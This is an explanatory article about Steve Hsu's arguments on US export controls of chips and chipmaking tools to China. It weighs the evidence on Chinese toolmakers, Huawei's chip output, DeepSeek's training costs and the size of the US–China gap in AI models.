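# Steve Hsu on the US–China AI race, export controls and decoupling

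## Who Steve Hsu is and what the chip controls do

Steve Hsu is an American theoretical physicist who comments regularly on the technology rivalry between the United States and China. Since 2019, US administrations of both parties have restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips and, later, to the machines that make them. Officials defend these export controls as a way to keep the most powerful AI from strengthening a military rival. Hsu thinks they have mostly backfired. He works in neither the chip industry nor foreign policy, and his background explains much of how he argues.

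Hsu studied at Caltech and Berkeley, taught at Yale and the University of Oregon, and is now a professor at Michigan State University. He was the university's vice-president for research from 2012 to 2020, according to Salzburg Global's profile *Stephen Hsu*. He told a podcast guest in 2023 that part of that job was to travel to Washington to support federal science budgets and discuss regulation. He said it is very hard to find anybody within fifty miles of the White House who understands science or technology. This is one lobbyist's impression, and quite a lot of his case against the controls depends on it.

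He has also founded several companies: SafeWeb (internet security), Genomic Prediction (genetic screening of IVF embryos), Othram (forensic DNA) and SuperFocus.ai, which builds AI systems for businesses on top of large language models. This experience is relevant to his best-known argument, that sanctions gave Chinese toolmakers the customers they lacked, because the argument rests on how hard it is for a new company to win its first order. None of his companies makes chips, and his contact with the chip industry is less direct. At Oregon he saw a master's programme send physics students to work for Intel and the Korean memory maker Hynix, and one of his former postdocs went to do AI research at Huawei. In a 2022 conversation Hsu asked his guest to correct him, since he was "not an expert".

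Hsu said in 2023 that he does not trade on his analysis of the chip war and follows it as an intellectual exercise, much as he would a branch of physics. He added that it probably offered large trading opportunities, and half-joked about starting a consultancy. TCV's staff page, *Steve Hsu*, lists him as an executive advisor to the technology investment firm since 2024. His disclaimer covers only his own trading as of 2023.

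### Where his views are recorded

Hsu has expressed most of his views on China in conversation, mainly on his podcast, Manifold. He has discussed US–China technology there since 2022, including in a January 2026 interview with the writer Dan Wang, *Industrial Maximalism and Its Discontents* (Hsu, 2026). He has also posted on X, written one article for *The Spectator* and appeared as a guest on other people's shows.

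These are good sources for what he believed on a given date, but rather weak ones for the facts he cites. He quotes figures from memory, and many of the striking numbers come from guests. He also hedges heavily, and the hedges matter. For example, his 2023 forecast that losing Nvidia would barely slow Chinese AI depended on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, being able to produce 7-nanometre chips at scale. The transcripts are machine-made and add errors. In the 2023 episode with TP Huang, an analyst of Chinese technology, the transcript attributes to Huang a passage about who studies electrical engineering in America, though the passage continues Hsu's sentence and Huang then agrees with it.

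### How a fab makes an advanced chip

The controls cut particular links in the chip production chain. In *Jon Y (Asianometry) on Semiconductor Tech and U.S.-China Competition*, Hsu divided the industry into design, fabs and lithography. His guest, who makes videos in Taipei about Asian technology companies, compared it to the restaurant business. Designers such as Nvidia, or Huawei's design arm HiSilicon, write the recipes. Fabs are the kitchens, and toolmakers sell them the ovens. The Taiwanese company TSMC is a fab that cooks only other companies' recipes.

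A fab builds the chip in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a circuit pattern through a mask, which acts as a stencil, and other machines then etch, deposit or oxidise material. Jon Y told Hsu that a 3-nanometre process has about 80 mask layers with 15 to 20 steps each, which makes well over a thousand steps in all.

Small failure rates compound over a sequence that long. If there are 1,200 steps, each succeeds 99.9% of the time, and failures are independent, only about 30% of the chips work. At 99.99% per step, about 89% do. This share is called the yield. The cost of processing a wafer is spread over only the chips that work, so if yield drops from 70% to 50%, each working chip costs 40% more.

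China's access is most restricted in lithography, which uses light to print patterns on chips. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light, which they produce by firing a laser at droplets of tin to turn them into plasma. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells working EUV machines. In 2022 Hsu put the price at $100 million to $200 million each. SMIC tried to buy one, but American pressure stopped the sale.

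A fab can still make 7-nanometre chips without EUV. (The number is the name of a manufacturing generation and no longer measures anything on the chip.) DUV light cannot print the densest layers in a single exposure, so engineers split each one across two or more masks. They print one set of widely spaced lines, then another in the gaps, and repeat if necessary. Every extra pass takes machine time and must line up almost perfectly with the earlier ones, which raises costs and tends to lower yield.

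Whether that counts as success depends on whether the test is profit or security of supply, and both tests seem valid. Jon Y insisted to Hsu that a chip nobody would buy at its true cost is a "science fair project" and no basis for an industry. Hsu replied that the market price may be the wrong comparison for a country whose supply another government can cut off by decree, since such a country might want the capability even at a loss.

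### The controls, from Huawei to the cloud

The campaign began with Huawei. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, so American suppliers needed a licence to sell to it. In 2020 the department extended the restriction to foreign fabs that use American technology, and TSMC had to stop making the chips HiSilicon designed. Huawei kept selling phones, using Qualcomm processors that the US government let it buy, but without 5G. TP Huang, recalling the figures for Hsu, thought Apple's sales in China had risen from about 34 million phones in 2019 to about 58 million in 2022.

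Hsu grants that US intelligence agencies could have a legitimate worry about Huawei building other countries' 5G networks. But the TSMC cut-off wrecked Huawei's handset business, which he thinks posed no comparable threat, so he concludes that the motive for it was mainly economic. Jon Y suggested to Hsu that officials saw Huawei as one company whose parts funded each other, feared that HiSilicon's chips would spread to other manufacturers, and suspected that Huawei was a front for the Chinese military. Hsu agreed that officials probably thought this way, but he did not think it was consistent with American talk of free markets and a rules-based order.

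In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes export rules, went from restricting sales to one company to restricting sales to all of China. The new rules covered advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. A year later the bureau tightened the limits to cover processors that Nvidia had designed to fall just under them, and in December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more types of chipmaking tool. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, fairly describes the controls as expanding "in fits and starts" since 2022.

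US policy on chip exports changed course most visibly in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, which the Trump administration said in May it would not enforce. In April the Trump administration halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had built to satisfy the earlier limits, then reversed itself three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. A case-by-case licensing policy followed in January 2026. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

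Permission led to few sales at first. In July 2026 the head of the Bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China's own import licensing caused part of the delay. When China let in the first limited deliveries for ByteDance and Tencent in August, most of each company's allowance still had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Sales then picked up, and licensed chips of the H200's Hopper generation brought in $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved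 AI chips to China* (2026).

That same week, the US also restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad. Chinese companies had been renting these chips, a practice that the rules on physical exports did not cover. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold, according to Morrison Foerster, is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies. As of early December 2026, the most advanced Nvidia chips remain off limits to China, the H200 is legal to sell under licence but Nvidia has stopped shipping it, and large-scale remote access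 also needs a licence.

In its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to stop foreign actors from using American computing power "to threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". The dangers it lists are weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation. Its method is broader than its aim, because it tries to prevent military uses by undermining the ability of Chinese companies in general to train advanced models on American chips. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media because it considers them less of a threat, so the rule does not try to deny China computing power for every purpose. Hsu, speaking in 2023, took the goal of the 2022 controls to be hampering Chinese AI development, which is close to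 how the bureau now describes its method.

### Chips, tools and decoupling

People who argue about "the chip ban" often conflate three different things. One is denying chips, which means keeping finished processors from Chinese buyers. This affects AI developers within months, and a government can easily reverse it, as the US did with the H20. Smuggling and rented data centres weaken it.

Denying chipmaking tools means keeping EUV machines or American etching equipment from fabs such as SMIC. This works slowly, because it limits what China can manufacture years from now. It also depends on allies, since ASML is Dutch and other important toolmakers are Japanese. Some senators want to compel the Netherlands and Japan to match the American restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

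Decoupling is the separation of US and Chinese technology supply chains, whether governments order it or companies choose it. Export controls can cause it, but so can decisions by Beijing or by Chinese buyers who no longer trust American suppliers. For example, Washington had approved sales of the H200, but China was still refusing most deliveries. Technopolis News cites Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, who attributes the refusals to Beijing's wish to build demand for its own chip industry.

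The difference matters for judging Hsu because he discusses all three and could easily be right about one and wrong about another. His argument about Chinese suppliers is mostly about tools, his AI forecasts are about chips, and his warnings about lost American revenue are about decoupling.

Across these conversations he makes three main claims. The first is that the controls have helped Chinese chip and equipment suppliers more than they have hurt Chinese AI. The second is that China has the larger long-run advantages, especially its number of engineers and its industrial base. The third is that Washington policymakers misjudge both because they understand neither the technology nor China.

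## The argument that sanctions helped Chinese chipmakers

Hsu, in *Huawei and the US-China Chip War*, an episode of Manifold from September 2023, argued that US sanctions had solved a coordination problem for China's chip industry. The argument has five premises:

1. Chinese fabs bought foreign tools because local ones were riskier.
2. A start-up's main barrier is that customers don't trust it. It can usually match an established company's technology.
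3. The controls removed the foreign option, so fabs had to work with local toolmakers.
4. Local companies can catch up on most steps of chipmaking, though EUV lithography will take a long time.
5. Fear of new sanctions will keep fabs buying locally even if Washington lifts the current ones.

Hsu bases the point about trust on his experience with his own start-ups. He said customers avoid a young company even when its product is good, because it might run out of money or fail to scale up. This is especially bad for toolmakers, because a chipmaking machine improves mainly through use on a real production line. Every Chinese fab would benefit from good local suppliers, but the first fab to try them has to deal with their mistakes. According to Hsu, sanctions made all the fabs take on this burden at once.

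Hsu hedged this, saying he was "not sure that's actually the situation" and that the description "might only apply to certain subsets of the production chain".

### The cost of going first

Hsu's guest, TP Huang, gave an example from an account he had read by someone at SMIC. The company wanted to run a new fab in Beijing without American equipment, and the staff responsible for yield objected. They could get 90% yield on a 28-nanometre process with machines from the American company Applied Materials but only 75% with Chinese machines, and they expected to be penalised for the lower yield.

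If a wafer costs the same to process either way, each working chip costs 20% more on the Chinese line (0.90/0.75 = 1.2). Chinese tools would have to cut the cost of processing a wafer by a sixth to make up the difference. A fab that competes on price has no reason to accept the extra cost. SMIC's management insisted anyway because it thought the company could face sanctions. In Huang's telling, this happened before Washington restricted the whole industry.

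Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* reported that in 2025 SMIC and the memory maker CXMT were still using domestic equipment even though it had significantly reduced their yields. An engineer at Naura, China's largest toolmaker, said that chipmakers share data and settings from their foreign machines so that local suppliers can tune their own. Hsu thought start-ups had lacked this kind of help.

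### The Mate 60

Huawei's new phone, the Mate 60 Pro, prompted the 2023 conversation. It brought Huawei back into 5G phones after years of controls, with a processor that HiSilicon designed and SMIC made, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The phone surprised both Hsu and Huang. Huang had heard that Huawei would have to stack 12-nanometre chips, but the phone had a single 7-nanometre one. He judged the chip more power-efficient than a Qualcomm flagship from two years earlier, though less so than 4- or 5-nanometre chips.

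Hsu inferred that China was closer behind across the whole production chain than people had thought. Huawei seemed to be planning very large volumes, and its managers had presumably checked that SMIC could get the tools. But SMIC made the chips on foreign machines, which weakens this inference. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes China's 7-nanometre chips to DUV machines stockpiled from ASML, and adds that the Mate 60's chip fell short of the hype. The phone is therefore good evidence of what SMIC's engineers and Huawei's designers can do, but much weaker evidence about Chinese toolmakers.

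The phone's radio parts support Hsu's argument better. American and Japanese companies had long dominated the filters and amplifiers that connect a phone to a 5G network, and Huang thought a single American company held about 87% of the market for one essential filter. Huawei found a domestic source. These parts are hard to design but do not need the latest lithography, so a capable local supplier with a committed customer could catch up.

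### Where Chinese toolmakers gained

In July 2025 Hsu cited Nikkei Asia's finding that the combined revenue of China's top five toolmakers had grown by 473% since 2019. Four of the five reported record profits in 2024. Much like Hsu, Nikkei Asia says the controls created a golden era for Chinese equipment suppliers.

Revenue is a poor measure of capability, though, because it also rises when the market grows or when customers have no other supplier. World market share, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calculated for each type of tool, is somewhat better. The table shows CSET's figures alongside estimates from Tom's Hardware's *SMIC founder and AMEC CEO urge Chinese fabs to test domestic chipmaking* of how much of the equipment in Chinese fabs is Chinese-made. The etching and stripping estimates are for older processes.

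| Tool | What it does | Chinese share of world market, 2019 | Chinese share of world market, 2024 | Chinese-made share in Chinese fabs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry stripping | Removes leftover light-sensitive coating | 18% | 35% | Over 80% |
| Dry etching | Cuts the printed pattern into the wafer | 2% | 11% | 50–60% |
| Deposition | Adds thin layers of material | 2% | 7% | 20–30% |
| Lithography | Prints the pattern | Minimal | Minimal | Under 5% |

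The timing of the gains supports Hsu's argument. China's share of the market for machines that polish wafers flat rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, the first full year after the October 2022 controls. Engineering rarely improves that much in a year, so it seems more likely that fabs that had refused to buy the Chinese machines started buying them.

The main rival explanation is state support. Beijing's Made in China 2025 plan and its chip investment funds came before the 2022 controls. The Tianjin city government and an arm of Tsinghua University set up Hwatsing, the company behind the jump in polishing machines, in 2013. China also bought part of its position. Mattson, the leading maker of stripping tools, is an American company that Beijing E-Town acquired in 2016. The government launched another fund, with 344 billion yuan ($48 billion), in May 2024 while the controls were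 tightening, so nobody can cleanly separate the effects of state support from those of the controls.

But after nine years of state backing, Hwatsing still had few customers in 2022, which suggests that money alone was not enough. CSET concludes that the controls accelerated a push already under way and "almost certainly" contributed to the rise in demand. That conclusion seems about right given these data, and it is weaker than Hsu's description of the sanctions as "a huge gift". CSET also warns against using market share to judge specific capabilities. In atomic layer deposition, the most precise way of adding material and an important one for advanced chips, Chinese companies still had less than 1% of the market in 2024.

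### The foreign option never went away

Hsu's claim that fabs had no alternative to local tools is the least accurate of the five premises. China spent $38 billion with the five big American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. Some of this was stockpiling. But the controls targeted advanced production and particular companies, so fabs could still buy many foreign tools.

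In May 2026 Gerald Yin, the head of the toolmaker AMEC, appeared on Chinese state television with SMIC's founder, Richard Chang, to ask fabs to give local machines more trials. Yin complained that Chinese customers still default to foreign tools out of habit. Chang suggested starting with batches of up to 100 wafers to limit the risk. Yin has a commercial interest in making this complaint, but more than three years after the October 2022 rules, the two men were describing the problem that Hsu said sanctions had solved.

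Beijing has therefore also pushed chipmakers to buy domestic equipment. Tom's Hardware describes an informal target for domestic suppliers to provide half the equipment in new fabs, and puts their current share across Chinese fabs at roughly 35%, up from about 25% a year earlier. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a lower estimate of 20–30%, up from about 10% three years before. By either estimate, local toolmakers have gained a lot of business, but most orders still go abroad.

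The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, could make Hsu's premise more accurate. It would ban exports of immersion DUV lithography machines to all of China. A House committee passed it by 36 votes to 8 in April 2026, and it was in a Senate committee as of May.

### Lithography

Hsu was right to exclude EUV from his optimism in 2023, but his argument also holds up poorly for older lithography machines. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), which has been trying to build them for more than two decades, makes tools for 90-nanometre chips. One equipment executive told Nikkei Asia about a fab that had kept an SMEE machine for a year without getting it to work properly. The fab had been willing to try a local supplier, so lack of trust can't have been the main barrier.

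In 2026, Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, started mass-producing immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Reuters' *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) reports a plan to make about five machines that year and roughly 20 in 2027, with SMIC and CXMT among the expected customers. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). A source told Reuters that the Chinese machine needs more testing and remains far from matching ASML's. Still, leading fabs are taking delivery of an immature local tool, which is what Hsu's argument predicts.

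Chinese engineers have a prototype EUV machine, but it had not produced any chips as of August 2026. James gives an official target of 2028 for working chips and considers 2030 more realistic. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source, one component of such a machine. The company says 90% of the parts are Chinese. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the source produces only 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. A dim source exposes wafers too slowly to be profitable.

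The outside experts in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) are more pessimistic than the company. They doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. ASML's history gives some support to this view. It shipped its first sample machines in 2006, but chipmakers were not using the technology for their most advanced products until 2019. Chinese engineers might well take less than those 13 years, because they already know that the approach works, and ASML's engineers did not.

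Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that China may be announcing prototypes partly to convince Washington that the restrictions are pointless and should end. That possibility makes such announcements less reliable as evidence for Hsu's position.

### Has the policy backfired?

Hsu debated this question in 2025 with Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser on US–China affairs who was US director of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. The Spectator's *Have America's chips controls backfired?* framed their debate around the ideas that Washington wanted to widen the technological gap and that the controls may instead have spurred Chinese innovation and self-reliance.

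The controls may have both helped Chinese suppliers and slowed China's advanced chipmaking. A former Commerce Department official told Nikkei Asia that they had caused a slowdown, because a country needs EUV machines to make cutting-edge chips at scale. That is compatible with nearly everything Hsu says about etching and deposition. Someone who accepts both points has to weigh a delay in advanced chips now against stronger Chinese competitors later. People who expect the next few years of AI to be decisive will tend to think the delay is worth it, and Hsu's argument about suppliers gives them little reason to change their minds.

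### What American suppliers lost

Hsu also argues that the controls hurt American companies. In the 2023 episode, Huang estimated that Huawei's new processor could cost Qualcomm $9 billion a year, assuming Huawei sold 50 million phones a year and would otherwise have paid Qualcomm $180 for each processor.

This estimate is probably too high. The $180 price was the highest Huang had seen, and it was for Qualcomm's newest chip. He also recalled prices of $140 and $160, which would give an estimate of $7–8 billion. Huawei had been buying older chips, which were probably cheaper. The estimate also assumes that Huawei could have sold just as many phones with Qualcomm processors, even though those phones lacked 5G.

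The same calculation is more useful for explaining why Huawei could accept SMIC's costs. Huang estimated that Huawei could pay SMIC as much per wafer as TSMC charges for a 5-nanometre process and still keep a margin of about 50%, because it no longer had to pay Qualcomm's margin. Hsu pointed out that Huawei would otherwise have to pay that margin or might have no chip at all. Huawei could therefore accept a yield that would ruin an ordinary supplier.

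Huang thought American companies could also lose their sales of radio parts to Chinese phone makers, a market he valued at more than $20 billion a year. He argued that companies that lost this revenue would cut staff, and that their most experienced engineers would leave the industry. Hsu agreed that these companies' future revenues were at risk.

He also warned that the controls could destroy the share prices of Applied Materials and Lam Research, the two American toolmakers with the most direct Chinese rivals, but their sales held up much better than that. Lim (2025) writes in *The U.S.'s chipmaking sector is ringing the alarm* that the industry's warnings "rang hollow" for years while the AI boom pushed revenue to new records, although earnings reports in early 2025 suggested that the controls were starting to hurt the industry. The two companies and a third American company, KLA, still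 booked $19 billion in sales in China in their 2025 financial years, according to Tom's Hardware. Direct shipments of tools from the US to China fell by 34% to about $2 billion because much of the trade now goes through the companies' factories in Singapore and Malaysia, so American factories have lost more than American shareholders so far.

The larger danger will probably come when Chinese toolmakers become competitive internationally. Meghan Harris, an official in the first Trump administration, told Nikkei Asia that she expects this to happen and that it would be very hard to stop once it began. Price competition in China has already squeezed margins, which gives toolmakers a reason to look for customers abroad. AMEC's revenue rose 36.6% in 2025, while its gross margin fell by 1.9 percentage points.

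### Why decoupling is hard to reverse

Hsu said in 2023 that even if Washington lifted the sanctions the next day, Chinese companies would still choose domestic suppliers, because they would expect the sanctions to return. A chipmaking tool needs parts and servicing for years, so its buyer depends on future export policy as well as today's. Some of SMIC's foreign tools reportedly sit idle because the company can't get spare parts and service on normal terms.

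A company that fears being cut off has good reason to stockpile foreign machines while it develops local ones, so the heavy buying of foreign equipment does not necessarily contradict Hsu. The evidence suggests that fabs now want a domestic supplier in reserve, but not that they would refuse a better foreign tool if they could count on getting it.

Hsu argued in June 2025 that either self-sufficiency or interdependence can be rational for a country, depending on how much weight it gives to the risk of war or containment. Self-sufficiency protects a country if either happens, but interdependence is cheaper while it lasts because each country buys from the best supplier.

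Huang's yield figures give a rough idea of what using local tools costs. Suppose, for illustration, that local tools make a company's chips 20% more expensive, and that losing its supply would cost it five times its annual chip bill. The premium is worth paying if the chance of a cut-off exceeds 4% a year (0.20/5). After what happened to Huawei's phone business, few Chinese executives would put the risk as low as 4%.

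On this view, repealing the rules would not restore the trust that Chinese buyers had before 2019. Washington's reversal over Nvidia's H20 can only have reduced that trust further. The argument also weakens Hsu's causal claim, because Chinese planners who already feared containment had reason to pay for domestic tools before any controls existed. American hawks can use the same argument, because someone in Washington who thinks war over Taiwan is fairly likely should be willing to give up a lot of trade to avoid depending on China.

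## Which side has the advantage in AI

The United States has far more compute, the processing power for training and running AI models. China has more engineers and more electricity. Hsu thinks compute will matter less than Washington expects, and people and industry will matter more.

### Are 7-nanometre chips enough?

In 2023 Hsu argued that the controls targeted the wrong chips. He said that nobody builds weapons with leading-edge manufacturing processes, and that even the chips then used to train large language models were 7-nanometre. Cutting China off from 3- and 4-nanometre manufacturing would therefore mostly hurt buyers of flagship phones.

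He seems right about the hardware inside weapons. For example, TP Huang told Hsu on Manifold that the F-35 fighter's radar depends on gallium arsenide, which fabs can process without the latest lithography machines. But American officials worry at least as much about AI models that run in data centres. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Open-weight models* that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Such attacks don't require advanced chips in weapons, but training a model that can create them takes a lot of compute.

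Hsu's claim about training was true of Nvidia's A100 but was already becoming outdated, because Nvidia was shipping the H100, which TSMC makes on a newer process. Developers can still train models on chips made with an older process. Hsu's example is iFlytek, a Chinese company under US sanctions, which he believes trained a leading model entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. But the same work takes more of these chips and more power, and it is harder to say how many chips China can get.

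Hsu predicted that the export controls could hurt for a year or two and would do little after that, if SMIC could make 7-nanometre chips at scale. Huang told him that China needed "maybe a few hundred thousand" AI processors, far fewer than the chips it needed for phones, and Hsu agreed. This was probably their biggest mistake, because Huawei seems to have made about that many in 2025 and Chinese labs were still short of processors.

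Zixuan Li, a product director at Z.ai, the Beijing start-up that makes the GLM models, described the shortage to Hsu in an October 2025 episode of Manifold. Li said Huawei's chips worked well for inference (running a finished model), at perhaps 80% of Nvidia's level, but training on them was "not mature yet" and companies did not have enough chips for it. Two years after Hsu's forecast, SMIC had not met the condition he had set, so the forecast was not exactly wrong, but meeting that condition had turned out to be most of the difficulty.

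### DeepSeek R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons step by step before it answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks. Hsu told Huang that many people were realising "there's kind of no gap" between the two countries. He estimated that DeepSeek used perhaps one-thirtieth as much compute for its models as American labs did, and that R1 cost one-thirtieth as much to run as o1.

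The running-cost figure seems to be based on prices. OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens (word fragments) of o1's output, about 27 times the $2.19 DeepSeek charged for R1's. OpenAI had few competitors for such a model and could charge a large margin, so its costs were probably well below its price. But Hsu pointed out that American firms were already hosting R1 at very low prices, and they had no obvious reason to subsidise a Chinese model.

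The price advantage has since shrunk at the top of the market. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, costs $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Chinese open-weight models in general are still much cheaper to use, according to a Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

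The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the training of V3, the model R1 was built on, at 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That sum excludes earlier research, failed experiments, salaries and the later training that turned V3 into R1. Hsu was careful to describe it as the cost of the "core pre-training".

OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, so outsiders can't check the factor of thirty. Meta reported that training its largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek's engineers were therefore very efficient, but the public evidence supports a factor closer to ten.

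The cost of one training run is also a poor guide to what a leading lab needs. By October 2026 DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). That is more than 2,000 times the cost of the V3 run. Hsu had thought it plausible that DeepSeek would face no resource limits once its founder had met China's premier. Li told him that DeepSeek had more government support than any other lab, but not infinite resources, "because we don't have infinite sources here".

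### How many chips Huawei makes

Hsu guessed in early 2025 that Chinese labs would have no decisive disadvantage if they got "millions of 910Cs" within a year or two. The Ascend 910C was Huawei's best AI chip. Huang expected Huawei to sell about 1.5 million AI processors that year.

Later estimates are much lower. The US Commerce Department said Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Bloomberg reported that Huawei would double its output to 600,000 in 2026, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. Some of the difference may come from how people count chips, since each 910C contains two processors. But halving Huang's number to adjust for this still leaves it two and a half times too high.

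Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the White House under President Biden, uses these figures in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* to argue that Huawei can't catch Nvidia. He says the measure that matters is total computing power, the number of chips multiplied by the power of each. He puts Nvidia's 2025 output at about 5 million chips, each four to six times as powerful as Huawei's best. That is roughly 65 to 100 times the computing power of 300,000 Huawei chips. If Huang's forecast of 1.5 million Huawei chips had come true, Nvidia would still have had 13 to 20 times as much.

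McGuire expects the gap to grow. According to the two companies' own plans, Nvidia's chip for late 2027 will be 26 times as powerful as the one Huawei releases that year. If Nvidia makes 7.5 million of them, Huawei would need about 200 million chips to match it. If 30% of Huawei's chips work and 75% of those survive packaging, as McGuire assumes, Huawei would need 11 million wafers, about two-thirds of what TSMC processes in a year.

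McGuire accepts Hsu's premise that large numbers of weaker chips can do the work of better ones, and even assumes that nothing is lost in combining them. They disagree about quantity, and McGuire has the better evidence there. But his comparison is somewhat unfair to China, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Chinese labs use Nvidia chips too. He concedes that China could perhaps concentrate enough compute to make one company a real competitor. He also served in the administration whose controls he defends.

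Even Huawei's lower totals may overstate what SMIC can produce. McGuire says that many of the processors inside these chips were made by TSMC and reached Huawei illegally. CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million of them, enough for about a million 910Cs before packaging losses. Nobody outside Huawei knows how much of its output came from this stock, but once the stock runs out, SMIC will have to make the processors.

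Smugglers also brought in Nvidia's own chips. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a central estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a very wide range. That number is not far below Commerce's figure for Huawei's entire output a year later, and many of the smuggled chips were better than Huawei's. Hsu's argument that sanctions helped domestic suppliers may be right about chipmaking tools, but Chinese AI still relied heavily on foreign chips in these years.

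### The gap in late 2026

This extra compute has given American labs a lead of several months. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* on December 3, 2026, that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, which is similar to the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its October study of cybersecurity alone found a lag of six to seven months.

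The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private figure is probably closer to the truth.

The result of a comparison also depends on when it is made. Willison noted that in October Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 58 for the leader. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

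Hsu made his "no gap" remark at an unusually good moment for China. *How far behind are open models?* finds the smallest gap around the release of R1, but *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis index, finds the widest gap, nearly ten months, around V3, which DeepSeek released only weeks before R1. Li told Hsu that even DeepSeek could not repeat the R1 moment, and that the best closed models were ahead again.

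"No gap" fairly described some benchmarks in January 2025, but it was a bad forecast. Hsu's broader expectation that Chinese labs would stay close despite the controls has been much more accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China accepts a lag of one to two years in AI while it spends a decade catching up in chips. On most of these measures, Chinese labs are less far behind than that strategy allows.

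Comparisons of open-weight models leave out closed and unreleased ones. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its best models closed, and Li thinks foreigners underrate it for that reason. American labs have stronger models that they haven't released. A lag in months also doesn't measure how much AI a country can run. If two labs have equally good models but one can run fifty times as many copies, that lab has an advantage.

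Whether the lag stays small may depend on money. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-run contest as more about economics than ability, because labs need revenue to keep investing. Li described a version of this problem at Z.ai, which buys only the chips it can afford. Because anyone can download and host its models, he said, the company might earn 5% or 10% of the revenue from services built on them.

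### The data-centre "grift"

The day after R1 came out, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. Hsu called such projects "the AI infrastructure grift". He reasoned that if running a model had become 30 or 100 times cheaper, a plan based on solid projections would have changed, and he saw no sign of a change.

Spending rose instead. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025. They plan to spend a combined total of as much as $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

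Hsu's reasoning left out demand. If running costs fall by a factor of 30 and people use 30 times as much AI, companies need as much hardware as before. Hsu's own work is an example of heavy use. He told Li that he was doing physics research with specialised models that had "essentially kind of unlimited token budgets", and that the results were really impressive. He could still be right that the projections are shaky, since this doesn't prove that the data centres will pay for themselves.

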